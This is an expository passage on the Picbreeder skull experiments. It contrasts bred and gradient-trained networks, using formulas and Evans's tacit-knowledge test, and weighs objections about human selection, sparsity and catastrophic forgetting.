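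Kumar and colleagues changed one weight at a time in each network. In the bred network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorted the picture and almost always destroyed its symmetry. The hidden units of the bred network showed symmetrical patterns from an early layer onwards, while those of the trained network showed irregular patterns that became symmetrical only at the output. They found the same contrast for two other pictures.

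A simple formula shows how this can happen. Let bump(u) be max(1 − |u|, 0), which is 1 when u is 0 and falls to zero on either side. Two networks could draw a pair of eyes, three centimetres to the left and right of the centre, as follows:

shared: brightness = bump(|x| − 3)

separate: brightness = bump(x − 3) + bump(x + 3)

Both formulas give the same brightness at every point. If we change the 3 in the shared formula to 4, both eyes move outwards, but if we change one of the 3s in the separate formula, only one eye moves. By Evans's test, a network that uses the shared formula has tacit knowledge that the eyes are symmetrical, because one number sets the position of both. A network that uses the separate formula only happens to draw them symmetrically.

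The evidence for the skull is less exact than the formulas. Whether a change looks meaningful is judged by eye, and Kumar and colleagues selected the changes they show, although they tried to choose representative ones and published all the others. Sparsity may also explain part of the difference between the bred and trained networks. A bred network has few connections, so many weights must be zero in its layered form, while the trained network started with random weights everywhere.

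Walsh (2025), in *Science Corner*, a column on a blog about science and faith, raises the possibility that the people who chose pictures in Picbreeder favoured ones that changed in ways they could recognise. The neat division into eyes and mouth would then reflect human taste more than the advantages of open-ended search. This is a fair objection to a general claim about how to train networks. It is a weaker objection to the idea that the weights have content, since theories that base content on functions require just this kind of history, in which a part persists because of what it does.

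*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines whether the difference matters when training continues. Networks often lose an old ability while learning a new one, and the paper argues that the structure of the bred networks protects them against this. In the main test, the networks are trained on variations of their own pictures that changing one weight can produce. The control is a skull with an X painted on one side, which does not fit the way the network divides up the picture. The paper also discusses the obvious objection that training might succeed in the main test just by moving that one weight back and forth.

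Kumar and colleagues also changed many weights at once, in random proportions, and the bred skull still varied in meaningful ways. This is a reason to doubt that single weights in the bred network represent the mouth or the eye. If almost any small change to the weights produces another plausible skull, the information that skulls are symmetrical lies in how the weights work together, and the weight that opens the mouth is only the most convenient way to make use of it. There is even less reason to single out particular weights in the trained network. As far as these tests show, its weights have nothing in common except that together they produce the picture, so if they represent anything, they represent the skull as a whole.
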